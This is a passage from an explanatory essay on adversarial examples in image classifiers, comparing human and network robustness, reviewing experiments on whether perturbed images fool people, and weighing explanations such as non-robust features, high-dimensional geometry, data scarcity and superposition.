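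The best model was about as good as one trained person, and GPT-5.4 was somewhat worse. Its accuracy ranged from 38.4% on the faintest damage to 72.9% on the strongest. Letting models reason at length before answering lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons. The task is rather odd, since hardly anybody needs to tell level 2 blur from level 3. A model could also name a distortion without allowing for it when naming the object.

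Some photographs are difficult even without damage. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that researchers kept because ResNet-50 networks got them wrong. People get about 90% of them right. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of CLIP with extra training against adversarial perturbations got only 34% right, which was worse than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model of a similar kind, did better on nearly all the tests in the study. Much of the human lead on ImageNet-A comes from how researchers chose the pictures. They could equally collect photographs that people get wrong and networks get right, and the heavier sticker pictures in LAION-C are close to such a collection.

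### How many pictures does a child need?

If robustness only takes a lot of experience, young children should do poorly on damaged images and improve as they grow. Huber and colleagues tested this on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The children saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had black and white specks on up to 35% of their pixels, and others were warped so that shapes smeared. The experimenters told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures or left them out in the rain.

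Four- to six-year-olds made more mistakes than adults even on undamaged pictures, mostly because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, for instance, while adults recognised 97%. But as the damage increased, the children's accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as the adults', so they were already about as robust.

To compare this with networks, we have to decide what counts as a picture in a child's life. A child who is awake 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds by age five. Counting one new picture a minute gives 1.3 million pictures, about the size of ImageNet. Counting one for every eye movement, or about 2.6 a second, gives roughly 200 million. Huber and colleagues considered this whole range, and they counted the networks' pictures both with and without repeats.

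On the highest estimate, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen 779 million pictures. Only one network matched them on moderately and heavily damaged images, getting about 65% correct. It had processed 7.2 billion pictures, counting each of its 3.6 billion training images twice. On the higher estimates, two networks trained on ImageNet had processed about as many pictures as the youngest children, and they were 15 to 30% less robust. The comparison is closer if repeats aren't counted. A network with 14 million different training images is then roughly in line with six- and seven-year-olds, assuming a child gets a new picture about every eight waking seconds.

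The test slightly favoured people because the experimenters used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. That could raise human accuracy relative to the networks', but it doesn't easily explain why four-year-olds lose no more of their accuracy to noise than adults do.

People's ability to learn from less data could come from what they are born with, how they learn, or the kind of images they see. Lu and Thorat's group changed a network's shape bias through infant-style training without adding any photographs, which suggests that the kind of images matters. Head-mounted cameras show that toddlers see only a few objects of each kind, but see those few again and again. Huber and colleagues leave open whether this repetition is a handicap that children overcome or part of the reason they learn so well.

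## Are people fooled by images made to fool networks?

People and the best networks differ less on randomly damaged images than Comiter's argument suggests. Images computed to fool a network seem more likely to reveal a difference in kind, because people usually see nothing wrong with them. But a weak effect on people can go unnoticed in casual viewing, so several groups have shown people such images under controlled conditions.

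A claim that people were "fooled" can mean three different things. The image may shift their choices toward the network's answer, but so slightly that the effect shows only over a great many trials. People may be able to guess what label a network would give the image without seeing it that way themselves. Or they may confidently recognise the wrong thing, as the German sign classifier did when it gave a stickered stop sign a 95% probability of being a speed limit sign. Only this last kind of error would make people vulnerable in the way networks are.

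### A small pull on people's choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make any effect on people easy to detect. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was enough for people to notice.

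Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make some mistakes even on clean photographs when they see them so briefly, so a small rise in errors is detectable. The short view also gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked.

A perturbation might cause errors simply by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

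People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, but only by 4 to 9 percentage points, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose first experiment appears to use the same data. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, only 22 did worse with the upright perturbations.

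In another condition, Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and let them answer only "cat" or "dog". The changes were slightly larger, at 40 steps. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because poor picture quality wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

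Without a time limit, people generally weren't fooled. In a later, untimed version of the cat and dog test, 50 people got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that part of the original effect may come from perturbations hiding the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

Their own main experiments avoided both brief viewing and large changes. Nearly 1,200 people, recruited online, saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. No pixel value differed from the original by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, depending on the trial. The researchers used three kinds of pair:

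- Both versions showed a cat, for example, but one was perturbed to make networks more sure of "cat" and the other to make them less sure. People had to pick the more cat-like one. (A perturbation could win here simply by sharpening the picture.)
- The photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation in mirror image.
- One version of, say, an omelette had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say in some blocks which was more cat-like and in others which was more truck-like.

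The omelette test is the most convincing, because a general preference for cleaner or stranger pictures can't explain why people gave different answers to different questions about the same pair. Averaged over all four sizes, people chose the image the networks predicted about 54% of the time with the first kind of pair and 56% with the other two.

With changes of only 2 steps, people followed the perturbation in the omelette test on 52% of trials. A network not used to compute the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. If an observer responds to the perturbation on a share $q$ of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected rate of following it is $0.5+q/2$. On that assumption, people responded to the perturbation on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. One person would need to make about 2,500 choices for a rate of 52% to be two standard errors above chance.

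People weren't aware of being influenced, either. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a plain-language account, reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, since neither picture looked anything like a cat. When people had to name a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps. That is twice the limit at which the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores zero, though the pictures and tasks were different.

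The pull is still hard to reconcile with the view that networks use features people can't see. Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a transformer-style network. People clearly preferred the transformer-style network's images as examples of the target. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and its shape bias was somewhat higher (46.9% against 41.7%). So people and networks seem to respond to some of the same weak cues in these perturbations, but the cues decide the network's answer and barely affect a person's.

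### Guessing what the machine would say

Some images made to fool networks are abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. An evolutionary program can produce patterns that a network confidently labels "bagel" or "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people, on five sets of images and reported that 81% to 98% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

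These percentages are the shares of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, even if only slightly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average rate of agreement.

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
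| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 possible wrong digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
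| 3D objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. Of the 335 participants who chose among 48 labels, none matched the network on half the images.

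Ten per cent agreement is still about five times chance, so people were detecting something in the images. Much of the agreement came from a few images. One that the network called "chainlink fence" looked like one, and others had a colour or curve that ruled out most of the available labels. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance.

To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and replaced the random alternative labels with competing ones. One pattern was a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". That label is easy to guess among three random alternatives, but the competing ones were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain an orange curve too. On average, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

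The experimenters picked competing labels by eye for being tempting, which partly explains the low agreement. But the network had the same labels among its 1,000 options and still gave its own choice more than 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone had earlier tried to make the choice harder by offering the network's second-ranked label, which isn't necessarily the one that tempts people most.

The choice of images mattered as much. For the same ten categories, people's agreement with the network was well above chance on the patterns that people found most typical and below chance on the least typical ones, though the network's confidence was the same for both. Dujmović and colleagues also made new images of coloured static and asked people to pick out a named object, such as a robin, from three of them. Agreement was at chance overall and was not above chance for any single image. They then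 used 20 images that fooled nearly all of ten networks. With competing labels, two networks picked at random agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10%.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that poor eyesight could explain some failures, since the faintest perturbations are too small to change a pixel on a monitor. It can't explain all of them, because the same program made both the patterns that people could decipher and those they couldn't, and some other attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose.

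They also doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier can't express this distinction because it has to return a label, and the experiment forced people to do the same. Guessing the machine's label is therefore a poor measure of susceptibility. Someone who says "the machine probably thinks this is a bagel" has noticed a resemblance but hasn't been fooled. If anything, knowing that something can look like a bagel without being one is part of having the concept of a bagel.

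### Changes that alter what people report

The largest effects on people come from networks that have had *adversarial training*, which means training a network on images perturbed to fool it, with their correct labels. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used versions of ResNet-50 with and without this training to perturb images, then showed the images to people.

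They measured the size of a change $\delta$ by its length, taken over all 150,528 numbers in the picture:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

Each number runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers usually limited the length of a change to 30. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers estimate that random changes of length 30 hardly affect what people recognise. A change of that length spread evenly over the image moves every value by about 20 steps out of 255. But the program can also concentrate the change within the same limit, for example by moving every value in a 35-by-35-pixel patch by half its full range.

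The researchers recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the perturbation came from a network with ordinary training, people's answers hardly changed. When it came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers designed the perturbation to produce a particular wrong answer, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect.

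The changed images disrupted people about as much at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so a lack of time doesn't explain the effect. Disrupting people took a change about twice as strong as it took to disrupt an adversarially trained network by the same amount, a far smaller gap than between people and ordinary networks. Like networks, people do much worse with worst-case changes to an image than with average ones.

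Whether this counts as fooling people depends on what the altered picture shows. If the program adds enough catlike features to a picture of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their perturbations hadn't changed the true class, because people with unlimited time still gave the original answer. Gaziv and colleagues can't argue this as easily. *L-WISE* (2024), a follow-up that uses similar perturbations to make pictures easier for learners to classify, describes one picture where what looked like a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) likewise found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks could make a picture visibly more face-like, while those from standard networks looked like noise.

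The same doubt applies to adversarial accuracy, which assumes that no allowed change alters the correct answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some successful attacks within the usual limit of 8 steps also changed what a person saw. This observation was informal, but it suggests that in some of the cases benchmarks count as failures, the network may agree with people.

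A more recent experiment found limits to the likeness between people and adversarially trained networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks strongly disagreed. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each of the four networks tested predicted people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

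The networks' figure understates how well they match people. People had to choose one of two labels, and each network had picked a different one, so exactly one network agreed with the person on every trial. The four agreement rates therefore had to average about 50%, whatever people chose. A fairer figure comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Most people saw the same thing in these pictures, and an image that sways an adversarially trained network often does not have the same effect on people.

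(People don't always agree with each other. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate nearly 20,000 ambiguous digits and collected answers from 246 people to find those on which human opinion varies most. The mismatch also runs the other way: Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered images so that a network kept the right label after they had become hard for people to recognise, though only five people took part.)

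### What would count as fooling a person?

Experiments provide good evidence that altered images slightly bias people's choices, including when the changes are of a size that fools networks. People can also sometimes guess the label a network gave an image, though how often depends heavily on the images and the alternative labels offered. None of these studies has shown that the faint changes that fool ordinary networks make people confidently misidentify an image when they have time to look at it.

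Gaziv and colleagues come closest to showing that people are fooled the way networks are, but their participants had to pick one of nine animals, so they couldn't say "a dog with something odd on its face", and they didn't rate their confidence. To call people vulnerable in the way networks are, we would want them to name the wrong object confidently, in their own words, after a normal look, on most of the pictures tried. The change to the picture would also have to leave the object what it was. Wartime decoys have fooled people, but they did so by imitating real objects.

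Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people resist these images when they have enough time. Feedback in the brain may make people fundamentally more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody can compute from networks that work so differently from the brain. The experiments with adversarially trained networks give the second explanation some support, because these networks model human vision better and revealed changes that ordinary networks had not.

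The people in all these experiments looked only at pictures on a screen. Researchers could use an adversarially trained network to design stickers, put them on a real stop sign and ask people in passing cars what the sign was. This would be a clearer test than a photograph of a dog, because a stop sign is still a stop sign whatever anyone sees in it.

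## Why do small changes flip a network's label?

Small changes to an image that leave most people's answers unchanged can change a network's answer completely. Comiter attributes this to the network lacking the concept of the thing shown. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, based on the data, the geometry of images or the way a network stores what it has learned, but none has won general acceptance. Most of these researchers assume that thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, but they disagree about why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

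### A missing concept

In 2017, Brenden Lake, whose group built the handwriting program BPL, and colleagues made an argument similar to Comiter's. They said that people build causal models of the world and use them to explain what they see, while most networks only learn to recognise patterns. In the Bayesian example, the viewer who knew about stickers had a very small causal model.

If this is the cause, a learner with such a model should resist stickers wherever an attacker puts them, and people mostly do. A learner without one should stay easy to fool even if its designers fix other problems. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds that nobody built or trained networks to distinguish how something looks from what it is.

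But the account is vague about details. It would also hold if networks failed only when tape covered half the sign. It doesn't explain why pixel changes of two or three steps out of 255 are enough to flip a label, or why a change computed for one network often fools another, sometimes into the same wrong label.

### Useful features that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these flips to the data. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it rewards a faint pattern of pixels as much as a cat's ears if both predict "cat" equally well. If photographs contain such patterns, a network will use them, and an attacker can change them without a person noticing.

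Take two classes, written as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a feature $f$ scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose that two features, a sign's outline and a faint grain in its paint, are both +1 on stop signs and −1 on speed limit signs, so each has a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can shift the outline feature by 0.1 and the grain by 2, the outline's usefulness falls to 0.9 and the grain's falls to −1. The grain is called a *non-robust feature* because the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong label.

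To find out whether real photographs contain non-robust features, the researchers trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. With the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it went like this:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. It got 95.3% of the test pictures right.
2. They gave every training picture the next label in the list, so that cats became "deer" and dogs became "frog".
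3. They altered each picture in 100 small steps until the first network gave it the new label. The whole change could have a length of at most 0.5, which is about 2 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. A person still sees a cat with the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but these pictures and their new labels.
5. They tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

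A person who learned the names of animals from this set would call every cat a deer and score zero. The new network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave the label that person would have given on only 16.2% of the test pictures. When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random instead of moving one place down the list, a network trained on them got 63.3% right. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with the shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

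The pictures labelled "cat" in the new set showed birds, with faint changes that had pushed the first network towards "cat". The new network had only the birds and the changes to learn from. Since it often recognised real cats afterwards, the changes must have contained something that is also in real pictures of cats.

This account predicts that better training methods won't remove the weakness as long as the data contain such features and training rewards only accuracy. It also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, because two networks that learn from similar pictures will probably pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

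### Six comments

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that they reproduced many of the experiments with no failed attempts, although two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. The respondents mainly questioned the interpretation of the results.

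A change towards "cat" might add a trace of something quite visible, such as an ear. With random labels, such traces would be the only visible things that go with the label, and a network could learn from them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten features that provably withstand small attacks. It got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set. So visible traces explain part of the 63.3%, but apparently none of the 43.7%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the score for the ImageNet pictures.)

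Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also pointed out that mixing a robust feature with fragile noise produces a feature that is both useful and fragile. But an attack would flip only the noise in such a mixture, and a network trained on the altered pictures shouldn't do well on real ones.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels got 49.7% of the test pictures right. Wallace concluded that a trained network's wrong labels contain information about that network, and that the mislabelled adversarial examples are one case of this.

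Ilyas's group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this restates their own hypothesis. If the first network links green backgrounds with frogs, it will label some horses on grass as frogs, and a new network can learn the link from those mistakes.

Wallace's result makes the original one less surprising, because it shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the pictures. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and built adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. He altered each picture to make one network choose the wrong label while ten others still chose the right one. The altered pictures fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. He then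 repeated the experiment with shifted labels, allowing changes five times as large as the original ones.

| How the researchers altered the training pictures | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, against an ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, against an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack | 33.2% | 27.3% |
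| Nakkiran, attack that fools only one network | 2.8% | 70.8% |

In the second and fourth rows, the new network learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have from the same pictures and labels. Nakkiran's pictures also carried labels that the first network had given them, so wrong labels aren't informative just because that network assigned them. His examples exploit accidents of one network, which he calls bugs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing the bugs wouldn't remove the adversarial examples that use useful features, not that every adversarial example uses one. Both sides can be right, in which case a defender has to stop both kinds of example, since an attacker needs only one.

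### Signal, noise or artefact

A feature can predict labels without being a property of the thing in the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes the stricter standard that a truly useful feature should stay useful across different ways of training a network.

Researchers had tended to treat whatever a network picks up as either signal or noise. The philosopher Buckner suggests that non-robust features could instead be *artefacts*, which arise when a method of processing interacts with its input. The mislabelled-picture experiment shows that many of these features help with new pictures, which noise does not, but artefacts can also be informative. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is, although there is no flare in the scene. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the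 jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height.

In a hypothetical example, image compression leaves faint ripples around the lettering on a sign, and the ripples around "STOP" differ from those around "45". A network could use this difference to tell the signs apart, even though the ripples exist only in the image and not on the sign itself.

Buckner allows that features people can't see may still matter. Some birds, for example, see colours in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people, and those colours matter to them. Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends on what one wants to know. He suggests looking for the same feature with many methods, and asking whether changing the feature would change the thing itself.

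Transfer between networks is some evidence of the first kind, but networks of similar design could share artefacts, just as cameras with similar lenses share flares. The second test is more revealing for a stop sign. Cutting the sign into a circle changes the sign itself, while removing the ripples changes only the picture. Applying this test requires knowing what causes what, which is close to what Lake and his colleagues meant by a causal model. The missing-concept account may therefore be better for identifying which features a learner should ignore than for explaining why networks use them.

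### Too many dimensions, too little data

Errors can also lie close to every picture for reasons unrelated to what the features are. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with a known answer. A network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions from points on a larger sphere with the same centre.

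In so many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one draws the equator. A cap around one pole that covers even 1% of the surface therefore reaches nearly down to the equator, close to almost every other point. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

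where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share $p$ of a bell curve below it. With 1% errors, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. On a circle, a single stretch of errors covering 1% of the circumference would be more than 1.2 away on average. Doubling the distance of 0.10 would mean cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to less than two in a million.

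One trained network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search along the spheres still found some. The nearest error was on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

For the spheres, the only way to gain much robustness is to make fewer errors. But when Ilyas and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, an adversarially trained network was far more robust than a standard one even though it made about twice as many ordinary errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, partly because real images don't spread evenly over a sphere. The limit for the spheres also applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a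 feature for the two spheres that allows near-perfect classification even under attack.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, suggest that small changes flip labels because networks see too few examples. They proved, for a simple kind of data, that robust learning can need far more examples than accurate learning, whatever the training method or type of model. In this data, each class is a cloud of points around a centre in $d$ dimensions. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of such work, reports that an accurate classifier needs a fixed number of examples, however large $d$ is, while a robust one needs a number that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A few examples give a rough estimate of the centre along each dimension. The small errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds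 up all the dimensions, but an attacker can choose changes that make the errors accumulate.

More data should then help without any new concept, and on the spheres it did. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose boundary between the classes was always a stretched or squashed sphere. With unlimited fresh examples, it learned a boundary with no errors, so no adversarial examples existed. With a million examples, its estimated error rate was well below one in a billion, but the boundary was wrong along most of the 500 dimensions. (The researchers had chosen a design that suited the task, which is a kind of knowledge too. A more ordinary network still had adversarial examples after 50 million training points.)

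A shortage of data doesn't easily explain the result with the mislabelled pictures. If attacks exploited only errors caused by too little data, training another network on pictures altered towards "cat" wouldn't help it recognise real cats. Ilyas and colleagues think the shortage-of-data account is compatible with the fragile-features account, because a network that has to ignore fragile features learns less from each picture and so needs more of them.

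### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of those lists. If the directions are at right angles to each other, a layer with 100 numbers has room for 100 features. It can hold many more if the directions are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement called *superposition*. The features then interfere with each other slightly, but this matters little as long as few of them occur in any one picture. Nelson Elhage and colleagues connected superposition with adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), though they hesitated to say how much it explains in practice.

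Suppose that a layer has only two numbers and must hold three features: an octagon, speckles and stripes. It can use three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_{\text{oct}}=(1,0), \qquad f_{\text{spk}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_{\text{str}}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer's output $h$ is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength $a$ of its feature. The next layer reads off a feature by multiplying $h$ by its arrow, number by number, and adding up. Any two different arrows give −½, so the reading for the octagon is

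$$h\cdot f_{\text{oct}}=a_{\text{oct}}-\tfrac12\,(a_{\text{spk}}+a_{\text{str}})$$

A picture with a full-strength octagon and nothing else gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network replaces negative readings with 0, as many do, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. Two numbers can therefore store three features without error, as long as only one feature occurs at a time.

Now an attacker adds speckles and stripes, each at a strength of 0.6. The output becomes (0.4, 0), so the octagon's reading falls to 0.4 and the other two are −0.2, which count as 0. If the network registers an octagon only when the reading is at least 0.5, it misses this one, although the attacker never touched the outline. If the output had three numbers and the arrows were at right angles, the octagon's reading would have stayed at 1.

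A strength of 0.6 is not a small change, but a real layer has far more features to exploit. If 100 features each overlap with the octagon by −0.1, raising each by 0.1 lowers the octagon's reading by 1. Raising features with a positive overlap can likewise produce a reading for something that isn't there.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. They varied how often the inputs were zero, which changes how many features a network packs in. Packing in more features made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training made them pack in fewer. The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because these networks only have to copy their inputs, so little besides interference can go wrong.

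Nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis trained *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a layer's output using a few active features from a long list. The approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last group of layers, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average, and a picture altered by a many-step attack activated 351. A single-step attack raised the number only to 128, though such attacks often fool networks too.

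Superposition would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they would mix many unrelated features. It also predicts that a more robust network can represent fewer features, because its features must overlap less. It would explain the mislabelled pictures only if separately trained networks pack their features in similar ways. Otherwise, a network trained on pictures that exploit another network's interference would not learn to recognise cats.

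The ResNet-18 results don't establish the direction of causation. Adversarial training may make a network drop its fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, which would leave fewer to represent in superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues for the interference mechanism, but Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be one of several causes.

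### What would tell the accounts apart?

A good test of an explanation would change only the proposed cause. For superposition, that would mean reducing the overlap between a real network's features without changing the features themselves, which nobody knows how to do. Ilyas and colleagues came closer to such a test for non-robust features by filtering them out of the training images.

The researchers started with an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, say of a cat, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last layer of features as the cat did. They labelled the new picture "cat". It now contained the features the network used to recognise cats, and nothing else in it had a systematic connection with the label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated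 the process using an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one to make the pictures.

| Training method and pictures | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
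| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

This result directly challenges the claim that networks are fragile because they lack concepts. The filtered pictures contained less information than the originals, and the fresh network had no extra information about what a cat is. Its accuracy under the smaller attack still rose from about 4% to 48%.

Comiter could object that the filter introduced a small part of the human concept, which researchers include when they define the set of allowed changes. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe robust training as a way of imposing human assumptions. But the rule that tiny changes leave the label the same applies to cats, trucks and every other class, and it includes nothing about parts, purposes or causes.

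Small changes can flip a network's label even without this rule, as a toy example of Nakkiran's shows. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a little random noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the training pictures, the network was robust. After 20 passes, it had fitted almost all the wrong labels too, and a change of 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, flipped its answer on almost every test picture. It is hard to believe that the network learned a concept of black in one pass and then lost it. But telling black from white hardly takes a concept, so the example shows only that overfitting can cause fragility by itself.

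A missing concept therefore can't be the whole cause. It could still partly explain why people do better, since someone who knows how signs are made has reason to ignore a faint grain in the paint, even if it predicts the label well. The filtered pictures also protected only against changes that are hard to see, and a strip of tape is a much larger change.

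## Does any network hold the concept of a stop sign?

Whether networks have concepts is a separate question from why small changes fool them. Comiter inferred an answer to the first question from networks' failures. Researchers who have looked inside networks give different answers, partly because they disagree about what would count as finding a concept there.

Accurate labelling is too low a standard for deciding that a network holds the concept of a stop sign, because the German sign classifier that stickers fooled would meet it. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) used this standard for image classifiers in an experiment on zebras, pizzas and other familiar things. It counted a language model as knowing a concept if the model could answer questions such as "What is a zebra?" Those standards were enough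 for the experiment's purpose.

A concept also covers what a thing is for and which changes leave it the same thing, which suggests four stricter tests:

1. *Common response.* Some part of the network responds alike to a photograph of a stop sign, a drawing of one and the written words. Neuroscientists have tested people in this way.
2. *Use.* The network's answer depends on that response. Otherwise the response could be an idle by-product of training.
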